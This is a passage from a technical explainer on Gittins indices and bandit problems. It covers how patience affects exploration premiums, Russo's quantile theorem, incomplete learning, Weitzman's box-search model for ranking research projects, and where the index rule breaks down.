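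At γ = 0.75, an index of 0.7465 is equivalent to receiving a certain 0.7465 in every period, which is worth a discounted total of about 2.99. The glossary entry *Gittens Index* wrongly describes it as equivalent to a single immediate payout of 0.7465.

### Why patience never lowers an index

The index rises with γ in this example, and raising γ never lowers it for any arm. An agent following the best quitting rule for some γ continues only when the remaining payoffs are expected to average at least as much as the index, because otherwise quitting at that point would give a better average. Raising γ gives more weight to those later payoffs, so the average under the same rule cannot fall, and the best rule for the new γ may give a higher one.

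How much the index rises depends on how much is left to learn. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, tabulated the indices of coins with beta priors at three discount factors. They printed each index multiplied by the effective horizon, and the table below converts some of their entries back to payoffs per period.

| Beliefs | Mean | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.9 |
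|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.536 | 0.576 | 0.635 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.5 | 0.509 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Beta(100, 100) | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.504 |
| Beta(30, 20) | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.608 | 0.616 |

Gittins and Wang proved that, of two coins with the same mean, the more uncertain one has the larger premium. In the table, this difference grows with the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.144 to the index of an untried coin but less than 0.004 to that of a Beta(100, 100) coin.

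Raising the discount factor can change which coin the agent should choose. The coin in the last row is well tested and has a mean of 0.6. At γ = 0.5 the agent should choose it over an untried coin, because its index is 0.604 and the untried coin's is 0.559. At γ = 0.75 the untried coin's index is slightly higher, and at γ = 0.9 it is well ahead.

But a higher index does not always change what the agent does. Suppose the fallback pays 0.5 and the coin's mean is a little lower, as with Beta(1, 2), Beta(2, 3), Beta(3, 4) or Beta(4, 5). At γ = 0.75 their indices run from 0.426 to 0.484, so the agent refuses all four, as it would if it cared only about the next toss. At γ = 0.9 all four indices are above 0.5, though Beta(1, 2) is only at 0.5001. One success raises each coin's mean only to 0.5, which is no better than the fallback, so the agent has to be patient enough to wait for two.

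For more patient agents, two simple formulas bound the index of an untried coin. The index is below √H/(1 + √H), where H = 1/(1 − γ), because that would be its value if one toss revealed the bias exactly. It is at least 1/γ − 1/ln H, the average for an agent that always quits at the first tails. At γ = 0.99 the index lies between 0.79 and 0.91, and at γ = 0.999 between 0.86 and 0.97. It approaches 1 more slowly than the index of the one-trial method because a coin that nearly always lands heads is rare and takes many tosses to recognize.

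Kelly (1981), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, found that as γ approaches 1 the best rule is to choose the coin with the fewest failures, breaking ties in favor of the most successes. An untried coin then outranks a coin with a thousand successes and one failure, because it is more likely to have a bias very close to 1. The chance that an untried coin's bias is within x of 1 is x. After one failure, that chance is roughly proportional to x² for small x, so it falls below x when x is small enough, however many successes the coin has had. A discount factor of 0.9 is far from this limit, and a coin with three successes and one failure still ranks above an untried one, with an index of 0.754.

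### Russo's theorem for normally distributed payoffs

The near-perfect coins in Kelly's rule suggest that a very patient agent judges an arm by how good it could plausibly be. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, makes this exact for an arm whose payoffs are normally distributed around an unknown average θ. Suppose the agent's current beliefs about θ are also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

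G = μ + σ Φ⁻¹(γ) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

Here Φ⁻¹(γ) is the γ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability γ. So in the limit the index is the γ-quantile of the agent's posterior for θ. At γ = 0.99, the index is 2.33 standard deviations above the posterior mean, and θ has a 1% chance of exceeding it. Such a high but still plausible estimate is called an upper confidence bound.

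The one-trial method gives a rough idea of why the quantile appears. In that method, an agent with a fallback of 0.5 should try an arm whose chance of success is as low as about 1/H, because a success brings gains over H periods and a failure wastes about one. Here, too, the agent should try an arm as long as its chance of beating the fallback is not much below 1/H = 1−γ. The γ-quantile is the highest fallback that the arm has this much chance of beating.

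Chang and Lai found the connection in 1987, in *Optimal Stopping and Dynamic Allocation*, but Russo calls their analysis inaccessible to most bandit researchers. Russo's proof bounds the index above and below by quantities that both grow like √(2 ln H).

The ceiling comes from a luckier agent, one for whom a single use of the arm reveals θ exactly. This is the device Edwards uses to get a starting range for the index of a coin. Better information can only help, so this agent can afford a higher charge per use than the real one. It pays the charge once, learns θ, and stays only if θ is above the charge. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the highest charge λ it can afford satisfies

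λ = γ/(1−γ) × E[(θ − λ)⁺],

where (θ − λ)⁺ is the amount by which θ exceeds λ, or zero if it doesn't. The left side is the expected loss in the first period and the right side is the expected gain in all later ones. Under a normal distribution the expected excess shrinks roughly like e^(−λ²/2) as λ rises. To balance a horizon of H, λ²/2 has to be about ln H, which gives λ ≈ √(2 ln H).

For the lower bound, Russo uses a deliberately crude agent that plays the arm for a fixed number of periods L, then leaves if its estimate of θ is below the charge and stays forever otherwise. The best quitting rule must do at least as well. With σ = 1, Russo sets L to the noise variance times (ln H)². This is long enough to make the estimate of θ nearly exact as H grows, while any losses over those L periods become negligible next to gains proportional to H. The highest charge at which this agent breaks even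 therefore also grows like √(2 ln H), and so does the index, because it lies between the two bounds.

The premium grows very slowly with the horizon. A horizon of 100 periods corresponds to a quantile of 2.33 and a horizon of a million to 4.75, so making the horizon ten thousand times longer roughly doubles the premium. With normal beliefs, arms much better than the current estimate are so rare that even a very patient agent should not expect to find one.

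### How far the theorem holds at ordinary discount factors

Russo's result describes a limit, but we can use the ceiling on the index to test it at particular values of γ. For a standard normal prior, the ceiling is about 0.90 at γ = 0.9, where the quantile is 1.28. At γ = 0.99, the ceiling is 1.72 and the quantile is 2.33. The quantile therefore exceeds the index by at least 0.38 in the first case and 0.61 in the second.

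The gap also closes very slowly, and is still 0.65 at γ = 0.999 and 0.63 at γ = 0.999999. At γ = 0.5 the quantile is instead too low, because it equals the mean and so gives no premium, while the true premium is positive. The theorem therefore shows what kind of quantity the index becomes for patient agents, but an agent using the γ-quantile as its index would explore too much at every γ likely to arise in practice.

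Observation noise makes the gap larger. Yao (2006), in *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*, proved that the index never rises when payoffs become noisier. In the proof, an agent that sees cleaner payoffs can add random noise to them before deciding whether to quit, and so copy anything an agent with noisier payoffs does. It can therefore do at least as well.

Yao also reproduces index values from Gittins's tables. Rescaled to a standard normal prior, they give the last two columns below.

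| γ | γ-quantile | Ceiling (no noise) | Index, noise variance 10 | Index, noise variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.72 | 1.12 | 0.55 |
| 0.995 | 2.58 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 0.73 |

The agent needs ten trials to halve the variance of its beliefs when the noise variance is 10, and a hundred when it is 100. A hundred trials is ten times the effective horizon at γ = 0.9, so by the time the agent knew whether the arm was good, the trials that carry most of the discounted weight would be over. At that noise level the premium is only 0.16, about an eighth of the estimate from the quantile.

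The lower bound in Russo's proof fails for the same reason. With a noise variance of 10 and γ = 0.99, the trial phase L would last 213 periods, over twice the effective horizon. At γ = 0.999999 it would last about 1,900 periods out of a million, and only then is the loss from exploring small. Russo warns that rules based on upper confidence bounds don't weigh the time needed to explore against the horizon, and can explore wastefully when noise is large for the time available.

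When learning is slow, the premium grows faster with the horizon than the √(2 ln H) rate implies. At a noise variance of 100, lengthening the horizon from 10 periods to 100 multiplies the premium by 3.5. Yao's approximation for this range grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. Growth slows to the √(2 ln H) rate only once the agent has ample time to learn, and the rarity of excellent arms then limits it.

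### Incomplete learning

An agent that follows the index rule can settle permanently on an inferior arm, which economists call incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a shop that does not know how demand depends on price and can learn only from sales at the prices it charges. Each price is an arm. Rothschild showed that a shop that prices optimally may never find out which price is best. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, showed that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a general class of bandit problems in which following the Gittins index is optimal.

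Take an agent with γ = 0.9, a fallback that pays 0.65, and an untried coin. The coin's index is 0.703, so the agent tries it, but if the first toss fails, the index falls to 0.500 and the agent leaves for good. Yet the coin may well have been the better method. With a uniform prior, the probability that the bias is above 0.65 and the first toss fails anyway is

∫ (1−θ) dθ from 0.65 to 1 = 0.35²/2 ≈ 0.061.

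So the agent abandons a better method after a single trial about 6 per cent of the time. It also quits after one success followed by one failure, because the index in Weber's table is then 0.635, below the fallback's 0.65. This adds nearly 5 percentage points, and later quitting points bring the total to more than 12 per cent. The coin is better than the fallback in 35 per cent of cases, so the agent misses over a third of the better methods. At γ = 0.75 it misses all of them, because the coin's index starts at only 0.621 and the agent never tosses it.

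At γ = 0.9, the agent is right to give up on some good coins. Giving every coin a longer trial would let it keep more of the good ones, but it would also spend more periods on bad ones, and that loss would outweigh the gain.

An agent that underrates an unknown arm stops collecting evidence about it, so a bad start can leave the agent's estimate permanently too low. The error from a lucky start doesn't last, because an agent that overrates the arm keeps using it and collects the evidence that corrects the estimate.

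Incomplete learning becomes rarer as γ rises, but at any γ below 1 some run of blank days is long enough to end the search. For the doctoral student deciding about a new research project, an erratic project is better than a steady one, but two days in three are blank. With γ = 0.7 the student gives up after one blank day and so misses two-thirds of erratic projects. With γ = 0.9 the student gives up after three blank days, and 30 per cent of erratic projects begin that way. The share falls to 3.9 per cent at γ = 0.99, where the student gives up after eight blank days, and to 0.34 per cent at γ = 0.999, where the student gives up after fourteen. Each tenfold increase in the horizon cuts the chance of missing an erratic project by a factor of roughly eight to eleven.

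An agent can eventually learn the truth without giving up much payoff. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved for a related class of problems that some policy always comes as close as one likes to the best possible payoff and still lets the agent learn everything its data could reveal. Discounting makes this possible, because experiments far enough in the future reduce the discounted payoff very little. In the coin example, the agent could follow the index rule for 66 periods and then toss the coin every tenth period forever. It would learn the bias as exactly as it liked, and at γ = 0.9 this would lower its discounted payoff by less than 0.01.

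Easley and Kiefer add that other policies with almost the same payoff behave very differently in the long run, so it is hard to predict from γ alone what an agent will eventually know. Whether the agent ever finds the better method could depend on a slight preference for knowledge or a small departure from the optimal rule, even though either would barely change its discounted payoff.

### When patience makes no difference

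So far, a more patient agent has always been at least as willing to leave its fallback. *A Class of Bandit Problems Yielding Myopic Optimal Strategies* (Banks and Sundaram, 1992) describes a class of problems in which patience does not affect the optimal choice. Every arm is one of the same two types, each type has its own distribution of payoffs, and the agent does not know which arms are which. The only optimal choice at every γ is the arm with the highest expected immediate payoff, whatever the shape of the two distributions.

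When each arm is one of two types, the agent's beliefs about it come down to one number, the probability that it is the better type. Banks and Sundaram proved that the Gittins index always rises with this probability. The expected immediate payoff does too, so the index and the payoff rank the arms in the same order. Beliefs about a coin with a beta prior take two numbers to describe, the mean and the length of the coin's record, so one coin can have a lower mean than another and still have a higher index.

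Suppose two new methods each pay either 1 forever or 0 forever, and their probabilities of paying 1 are 0.5 and 0.6. The agent is more uncertain about the first, since an outcome with two possibilities is most uncertain when each has probability 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the first also has the larger exploration premium, 0.41 against 0.34. But the second has the higher index, 0.94 against 0.91, so the agent should still try it first. Increasing γ to 0.99 raises the indices to 0.990 and 0.993 but does not change their order.

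The agent in such a problem still learns, but it never accepts a lower expected payoff now in order to learn more. Suppose the two types are coins that land heads 80 and 40 per cent of the time, and the probabilities of being the better type are again 0.5 and 0.6. If the agent tosses the second coin and gets tails, the probability that it is the better type drops from 0.6 to one-third, and the agent should switch to the first. An agent that cared only about the next toss would make the same choices.

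Adding a fallback with a payoff between those of the two types brings back the conflict between exploring and exploiting, as the sure 0.5 does in the one-trial example. The fallback is a third kind of arm, so the two-type result no longer applies.

More patience therefore guarantees at least as much exploring only when the fallback is fixed. Raising γ never lowers an index, so an agent with a higher γ tries every arm that a less patient one would try, and sticks with it at least as long. When the alternatives are themselves uncertain, their indices rise too, and the choice depends on which rises more. It may shift towards the less familiar arm, as it did with the untried coin and Beta(30, 20), or it may stay the same at every γ. If the fallback already gives as much reward as the new method possibly could, no degree of patience makes the trial worthwhile.

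## Ranking research projects that pay only when finished

A coin can pay on any toss, so an agent may earn while it learns. In most research, by contrast, the agent pays first, waits, and earns nothing until the project is finished, but it can then use a good result for as long as it likes. When several projects serve the same purpose, such as finding a cheaper way to make one product, the agent will end up using only the best result, however many projects it has paid for.

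Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) models this kind of search as a set of closed boxes. Each box costs c to open and holds a prize x. The agent knows how likely each possible prize is but learns the actual prize only by opening the box. It opens boxes one at a time in any order, stops whenever it likes, and keeps only the largest prize it has found. It may also start with a prize in hand. A fallback that pays m per period counts as a starting prize of m/(1−γ), which the agent does not collect while it searches.

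A box's reservation value z is the prize in hand at which the agent is indifferent between taking that prize and opening the box. If opening takes one period,

z = −c + γE[max(x, z)].

The left side is what the agent gets by stopping. The right side is what it gets by paying c, waiting a period, and keeping the better of x and z. This is the fallback definition of the Gittins index again, except that z is a total and not a payoff per period. Rearranging gives

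c + (1−γ)z = γE[max(x − z, 0)].

The agent pays c to open the box and loses (1−γ)z by collecting z a period late. In return it gets the expected improvement on z, discounted by one period.

Weitzman proved that the agent should open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop once the best prize found so far is higher than the reservation value of every closed box. This is a special case of the general index theorem in which the agent can work out the whole order before opening anything, and only the stopping point depends on what it finds.

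### Why a long shot can come first

Scully and Terenin give an example without discounting. The agent has a prize of 10 in hand and two closed boxes, each of which costs 1 to open. Box 1 holds 14 with probability 1/2 and is otherwise empty. Box 2 holds 18 with probability 1/5 and is otherwise empty. A box's index z is the prize in hand that would make opening the box and stopping equally good. For box 1, z = −1 + 1/2 × 14 + 1/2 × z, so z = 12. For box 2, z = −1 + 1/5 × 18 + 4/5 × z, so z = 13. The agent should open box 2 first because its index is higher, although it will probably be empty.

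Ranking by expected value would wrongly lead an agent holding a prize of 10 to stop at once, because after subtracting the cost, box 1 is worth only 6 on average and box 2 only 2.6. This comparison ignores the fact that the agent still has the 10 if a box turns out to be empty.

An agent that looks only one step ahead takes account of the 10 but still opens the boxes in the wrong order. Opening box 1 and then stopping is worth 1/2 × 14 + 1/2 × 10 − 1 = 11, and doing the same with box 2 is worth 10.6, so the agent starts with box 1. But if the first box is empty, the agent can open the other. With that option, starting with box 1 is worth 11.3 and starting with box 2 is worth 11.4.

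The order matters only if at least one box holds a prize:

- With probability 0.4, only box 1 does. Starting with box 1 then saves the cost of opening box 2, a gain of 1.
- With probability 0.1, only box 2 does. Starting with box 2 then saves 1.
- With probability 0.1, both do. An agent that starts with box 1 finds the 14 and stops, because a one-in-five chance of 4 more is not worth 1. An agent that starts with box 2 gets 18.

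Starting with box 2 therefore gains 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average and loses 0.4. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin note that in other cases looking only one step ahead can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

Prizes at or below z have no effect on z. If box 1 held 12 whenever it did not hold 14, its expected prize would rise from 7 to 13, but its reservation value would still be 12, and the agent would still open the long shot first. Weitzman explains that the agent could open box 1 at any time, so the only reason to open it now is the chance of a prize good enough to end the search.

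A box that holds R with probability p and is otherwise empty has an undiscounted reservation value of R − c/p, which equals the expected net gain, pR − c, divided by p. If two projects have the same expected net gain, the agent should therefore start with the one less likely to succeed. If all the prizes are equal, it should start with the project with the highest chance of success per unit of cost, which is also the standard rule for finding a lost object.

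In Weitzman's example, a research department chooses between two technologies at an interest rate of 10 per cent per period (γ = 0.909). Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Omega has the higher reservation value, 58.0 against 55.8, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, with a higher expected saving and a higher minimum. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha.

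Alpha is still the more valuable project. The department would lose more by giving up alpha than by giving up omega, and if it could develop only one, it should choose alpha. Reservation values give the right order only if the agent can go on to the next project.

The case for omega is stronger if neither project takes any time. Alpha's reservation value is then 70 and omega's is 140. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) points out, about a similar example, that an agent that opened the safer box first would go on to open the other whatever it found. Starting with alpha would therefore never save the cost of omega, whereas starting with omega saves the cost of alpha if omega succeeds.

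### How delay changes the order

If opening either of Scully and Terenin's boxes takes one period, the reservation values become (7γ − 1)/(1 − 0.5γ) for box 1 and (3.6γ − 1)/(1 − 0.8γ) for box 2.

| γ | Box 1 | Box 2 | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 13.0 | Open box 2, then box 1 if it is empty |
| 0.98 | 11.5 | 11.7 | Open box 2, then box 1 if it is empty |
| 0.96 | 11.0 | 10.6 | Open box 1, then box 2 if it is empty |
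| 0.93 | 10.3 | 9.2 | Open box 1 only |
| 0.90 | 9.6 | 8.0 | Take the 10 at once |

The agent should open the long shot first only if γ is above about 0.974. Between 0.917 and 0.974 it should start with the safer box, and below 0.948 it should never open the long shot. Below 0.917 it should take the 10 immediately.

Waiting acts like an additional cost, and costs reduce the reservation value of a long shot more. By the formula R − c/p, each extra unit of cost lowers that value by 1/p, which is 2 for box 1 and 5 for box 2. An impatient agent therefore gives up box 2 first, even though both boxes take the same time to open.

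Weitzman notes that a box's discount factor can also include the chance that opening it causes an accident that ends the search and destroys every prize, including the one in hand. If there is no other discounting and only box 2 carries this risk, a risk above 1.5 per cent is enough to put box 1 first.

### A ten-period project

Suppose the fallback pays 1 per period, and the agent can give it up for ten periods to work on a new method. With probability 0.2 the work produces a method that pays 5 per period forever. Otherwise it produces nothing and the agent goes back to the fallback.

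To find the index, write k for the length of the project, p for its chance of success and R for what the new method pays. The best quitting rule is to finish the project, stay with the method if it works, and leave if it doesn't. The expected discounted payoff is pRγ^k/(1−γ). The expected discounted time is (1−γ^k)/(1−γ) for the work itself, plus pγ^k/(1−γ) for using the method if it succeeds. The index is the ratio of the two:

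G = pRγ^k / (1 − γ^k + pγ^k).

For this project, G is 0.48 at γ = 0.9, 1.15 at γ = 0.95 and 3.27 at γ = 0.99. G equals the fallback's payoff of 1 when 1.8γ¹⁰ = 1, which gives γ ≈ 0.943, an effective horizon of about 17.5 periods.

A direct comparison gives the same answer. When the project ends after ten periods, the agent expects 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 per period from then on. The project is therefore worth 1.8γ¹⁰/(1−γ), while the fallback is worth 1/(1−γ). The project can also be treated as a box with no opening cost, a ten-period delay and a possible prize of 5/(1−γ). Multiplying the box's reservation value by 1−γ gives G.

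Ranking by expected value would undervalue this project too. The new method's expected payoff is 0.2 × 5 = 1 per period, no more than the fallback pays, and the agent loses ten periods' income to get it. As with the one-trial method, the whole gain comes from being able to return to the fallback. For the same expected payoff, that gain is larger when success is less likely but pays more. The project would require γ above 0.960 if it offered a one-in-two chance of a method paying 2, but only above 0.934 if it offered a one-in-fifty chance of one paying 50.

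How patient the agent must be depends mainly on how long the work takes. Let g be the expected improvement as a share of the fallback, p(R − m)/m, which is 0.8 here. The project is worthwhile if γ^k exceeds 1/(1+g), so the effective horizon must be at least about k/ln(1+g). With g = 0.8, that is 1.7 times the length of the project. A fifty-period project with the same odds and payoffs needs a horizon of about 86 periods. Singla's company, which could spend five years' profits on an even chance of raising profits by a tenth, has g = 0.05, so it needed a horizon of about 103 years.

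As long as no bad news arrives, the index rises during the work because k, now the number of periods remaining, falls. An agent with γ = 0.9 should not start the ten-period project, but should finish it if someone else has already done the first half, because the index with five periods left is 1.12. An agent that was right to start has no reason to stop partway unless it learns something that lowers its estimate of p or R.

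### Jobs that do not compete

Some projects pay a single reward on completion and leave the agent free to start the next one. The agent will then finish all of them eventually, and has to decide only on the order. Weber derives the index for such jobs by comparing two neighbouring ones. Job 1 takes t₁ periods and pays r₁, and job 2 takes t₂ and pays r₂. Doing job 1 first is better if

r₁γ^t₁ + r₂γ^(t₁+t₂) > r₂γ^t₂ + r₁γ^(t₁+t₂),

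which is the same as saying that job 1 has the higher value of rγ^t(1−γ)/(1−γ^t). This is the job's Gittins index. The denominator has no term for later use because the agent leaves the job when it is finished.

As γ approaches 1, the index approaches r/t, the reward per period of work. Less patient agents favour shorter jobs. For example, at γ = 0.9 a two-period job that pays 10 has an index of 4.3 and a ten-period job that pays 60 has an index of 3.2, so the short job comes first. At γ = 0.99 the indices are 4.9 and 5.7, so the long job comes first.

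Researchers seldom know how long a problem will take. Scully and Terenin describe an index for an agent who wants to minimize the average completion time of jobs of unknown length. For each possible deadline, the index divides the expected time spent by the chance of finishing by the deadline, and the lowest ratio determines the job's priority. Suppose a problem takes two periods with probability 1/2 and otherwise twenty. A two-period deadline gives 2 ÷ 1/2 = 4 periods per completion, while working to the end gives 11. The agent should therefore start this problem before a job that is certain to take five periods. If the problem isn't solved after two periods, eighteen remain, and the agent should switch to the five-period job.

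### Projects in stages

A research team can usually learn something about a project before committing the whole budget. Scully and Terenin extend the box model to two stages. The agent first pays to read a label with some information about the contents, then decides whether to pay again to open the box.

Suppose box 2, which holds 18 with probability 1/5, has such a label. Reading it costs 0.25 and opening the box then costs 0.75, so the total is still 1. With probability 0.4 the label is promising and the chance of the prize rises to 1/2. Otherwise the box is certainly empty. Without discounting, the index solves

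z = −0.25 + 0.4 × (−0.75 + 1/2 × 18 + 1/2 × z) + 0.6 × z,

so z = 15.25, compared with 13 when the agent had to pay everything at once. The box holds the same prize with the same probability, but the agent now spends only 0.55 on average, because it usually stops after the label. If the label cost 0.75 and the opening 0.25, the index would be only 13.75. It pays to learn cheaply before spending heavily.

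A project that would lose money on average if always completed can still be worth starting if the agent can stop after bad early results. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin consider a project whose two stages cost K₁ and K₂. The first stage raises or lowers the expected final benefit B by σ₁ with equal probability. An agent that must commit to both stages in advance needs B > K₁ + K₂. An agent that can stop after bad news needs only B + σ₁ > 2K₁ + K₂. If B = 8, K₁ = 2, K₂ = 8 and σ₁ = 6, the project loses 2 on average if always completed, but with the option to stop, starting it is worth −2 + 1/2 × (14 − 8) = 1.

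Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, take this to the limit of continuous review, without discounting. The agent can stop at any moment but receives the benefit only if it completes the project. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, and let the agent's beliefs about the final benefit be normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent should continue as long as

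E[Y | Y ≥ μ] ≥ C,

where Y is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose finishing costs 10. With no uncertainty, the expected benefit must be at least 10. With σ = 5 it need only be 7.9, and with σ = 10 only 3.0. With σ = 20 the agent should continue even if the expected benefit is −10, because it will stop before the end unless the results improve. The minimum falls below zero once σ is more than about 1.25 times C.

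This formula assumes that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman chose this assumption as a compromise, since one economist had suggested that uncertainty falls faster and another that it often falls more slowly. If the agent can choose the order of the stages, it should begin with those that provide the most information for their cost. For example, an aircraft maker can learn a lot from wind-tunnel tests on small models before it has spent much. *Torching the Haystack* (2013) likewise finds, using a model of drug development, that eliminating weak products early lowers the expected cost and shortens the time to market.

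Sometimes an agent can go ahead without doing research. An oil company can drill without a seismic survey, and a planner can choose between a coal and a nuclear power station on present evidence. Roberts and Weitzman show that if the two options look equally good and the uncertainty is reducible, the planner should always do some research first, whatever it costs per unit of progress. This is because even weak evidence can change the choice when the options are tied, and a planner who reviews the decision continuously can buy as little evidence as they like.

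Weitzman and colleagues used the continuous rule to assess whether the US government should subsidize liquid fuel from coal. Using figures from 1980, they assumed that $10 billion would pay for three to five full-sized plants and remove uncertainty about the eventual cost with a standard deviation of $10 a barrel. Under these assumptions, the programme was worth starting if coal liquids were expected to cost no more than $11 a barrel above the price of oil. If the government had to spend the whole $10 billion before reviewing the results, the acceptable gap would be less than half as large.

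The gap at the time was $14, so the programme narrowly failed at current prices. It passed if the real price of oil rose by more than 1.5 per cent a year and only the cost of the coal rose with it. Weitzman and colleagues thought such an increase plausible and recommended starting, but said the government should drop the programme if the estimates got worse or even failed to improve for some time. The inputs were rough, and several came from conversations with energy specialists, so the recommendation is less reliable than the method.

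### Gittins's work on research planning

Before the index existed, Gittins came to the subject by studying how to divide scientists' effort between competing projects in chemical research. *Optimal resource allocation in chemical research* (Gittins, 1969) gives the best policy for some cases with two projects. Whittle (1981), in *Arm-Acquiring Bandits*, proved that the index rule remains optimal in a model where new projects keep appearing while others are at various stages of development.

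Much of Gittins's later work dealt with the pharmaceutical industry, where projects are long and usually fail. Charalambous and Gittins (2008), in *Optimal Selection Policies for a Sequence of Candidate Drugs*, put the cost of a significant new product at over £700 million, spread over 15 to 30 years, and report that at most 20 per cent of candidate drugs get through clinical trials.

One question was how many scientists to put on a project. Beyond a certain size, adding people to a team reduces the progress each one makes. Gittins (1997), in *Why crash pharmaceutical research?*, found that companies facing competition should often go well past the most efficient size, because finishing early is worth so much. Even without competitors, finishing the ten-period project in six periods is worth 4.9 at γ = 0.95, or nearly five periods of the fallback's income. The agent should be willing to pay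 up to that much for the extra staff.

Another question was how to choose backup drug candidates. Chemists look for candidates within a lead series, a family of compounds with similar structures, and candidates from the same series tend to fail for the same reason. In *Models and software for improving the profitability of pharmaceutical research*, Gittins and Yu (2008) modelled how many series to develop and concluded that it is often worth paying to develop more than one, to reduce the risk of a run of related failures.

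Suppose a series of drug candidates is sound with probability 1/2, and each candidate from a sound series succeeds with probability 0.4, so any one candidate has a 20 per cent chance. Two candidates from the same series give a 32 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 36 per cent for two from different series. The expected number of successes is 0.4 either way, but a second successful drug for the same disease is worth less than the first, so the company should spread its candidates across different series.

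Charalambous and Gittins proved that with a fixed number of series and no discounting, the company should take candidates from each series in turn. If delay matters, and starting a new series takes longer than continuing an old one and may produce no candidate, the company should instead take a fixed number of candidates from one series, move on to the next, and never go back.

*Gittins-index heuristics for research planning* (1995) lists several complications of real research plans that the original index does not allow for: some tasks have to come before others, work on one task can affect another, and a project may succeed by a route that skips some of its tasks.

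## Checking whether the index rule applies

Under the index theorem, an agent does best by always using the arm with the highest Gittins index, but the theorem holds only under certain conditions, and most research programmes fail to meet at least one of them. The resulting loss from using the index rule varies from about 2 per cent in some of the examples below to more than half in others.

| Condition | Signs that it fails |
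|---|---|
| Discounting at a constant rate, with no end date | A deadline, a fixed number of trials, or a discount rate that depends on how far off the payoff is |
| Free switching | The agent pays again each time it returns to an arm |
| Independent arms | A result from one arm changes the agent's estimate of another |
| Unused arms stay as they are | Skills fade, offers expire, rivals catch up |
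| One arm at a time, and one way to use it | Several teams, a choice between a pilot and a full launch, or a better option due on a known date |
| A trustworthy prior | The best choice changes under other reasonable priors |

### Deadlines

Suppose an agent has three periods left and can work on jobs that pay only when finished. Job X takes two periods and pays 10, Y takes three and pays 14, and Z takes one and pays 5.

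- If the agent has only X and Y, it has time for just one of them and should choose Y. So Y needs a higher index than X.
- If it has only Y and Z, it again has time for just one and should choose Y. So Y needs a higher index than Z.
- If it has all three, it should do X and Z, which together take three periods and pay 15. But Y has the highest index, so the index rule starts with Y and earns 14.

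No set of numbers can satisfy all three requirements. Letting the index depend on the time left doesn't help, because every comparison takes place with three periods left. Discounting within the three periods doesn't help either, unless γ is below 5/7. Without a deadline the problem disappears, because the agent can finish all three jobs and Y comes last at every γ.

A deadline can also make the index rule fail when no task has to be finished. Suppose an agent has two tosses left, with no discounting, and can choose between two coins. Coin 1 is equally likely to land heads every time or tails every time. Coin 2 is fair with probability 5/7 and otherwise always lands heads. The agent should start with coin 1, which yields 1.321 heads on average, against 1.286 for starting with coin 2. If the agent also has a fallback worth 0.65 heads per toss, starting with coin 2 is worth 1.339 and starting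 with coin 1 only 1.325, so adding the fallback reverses the order of the two coins. The fallback helps coin 2 more because, without it, an agent that saw tails on coin 2 had no option better than an even chance of heads.

*Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) reports a 1985 proof by Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt that the theorem requires constant-rate discounting. The choice between one untried arm and a known fallback is less sensitive to the discount pattern. *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* (Berry and Fristedt, 1979) shows that an agent that has moved to the known arm should stay there, for a class of discount patterns that includes both deadlines and constant γ. An agent with a single new method and a deadline therefore still needs only a rule for when to quit the new method.

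For problems with several untried arms and a deadline, Niño-Mora's *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed Bandit Problem* proposed an index that depends on the number of periods left. The index is the highest charge per use at which the agent can break even before time runs out. For an untried coin without discounting, it is 0.591 with three tosses left, 0.556 with two and 0.5 with one, so the exploration premium falls to zero by the last toss.

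This index is a good approximation, but it does not always give the best plan. In the example with three jobs, it is 5 for X, 4.67 for Y and 5 for Z, which gives the right plan when all three are available. When only Y and Z are available, an agent who follows the index does Z and earns 5 instead of 14. Niño-Mora reports from preliminary experiments that the losses stay "within reasonably small limits". Large losses are most likely when the agent has time for only a few indivisible projects.

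Clinical trials have a fixed number of patients, so they break this condition too. In most of the trials simulated in *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (2017), the ordinary Gittins index with a suitable γ performed almost identically to an index designed for a fixed number of patients. The ordinary index also required less computation.

### Discount rates that depend on delay

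Under hyperbolic discounting, a payoff t periods away has weight 1/(1+κt), where κ is a constant. The weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. With κ = 0.2 per day, $110 in 31 days is worth 15.3 and $100 in 30 days is worth 14.3, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, which is worth 91.7, so the agent takes the $100. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people reverse their preferences in this way. An agent with a constant discount factor γ never does, because on both dates it prefers the $110 only if 110γ is more than 100.

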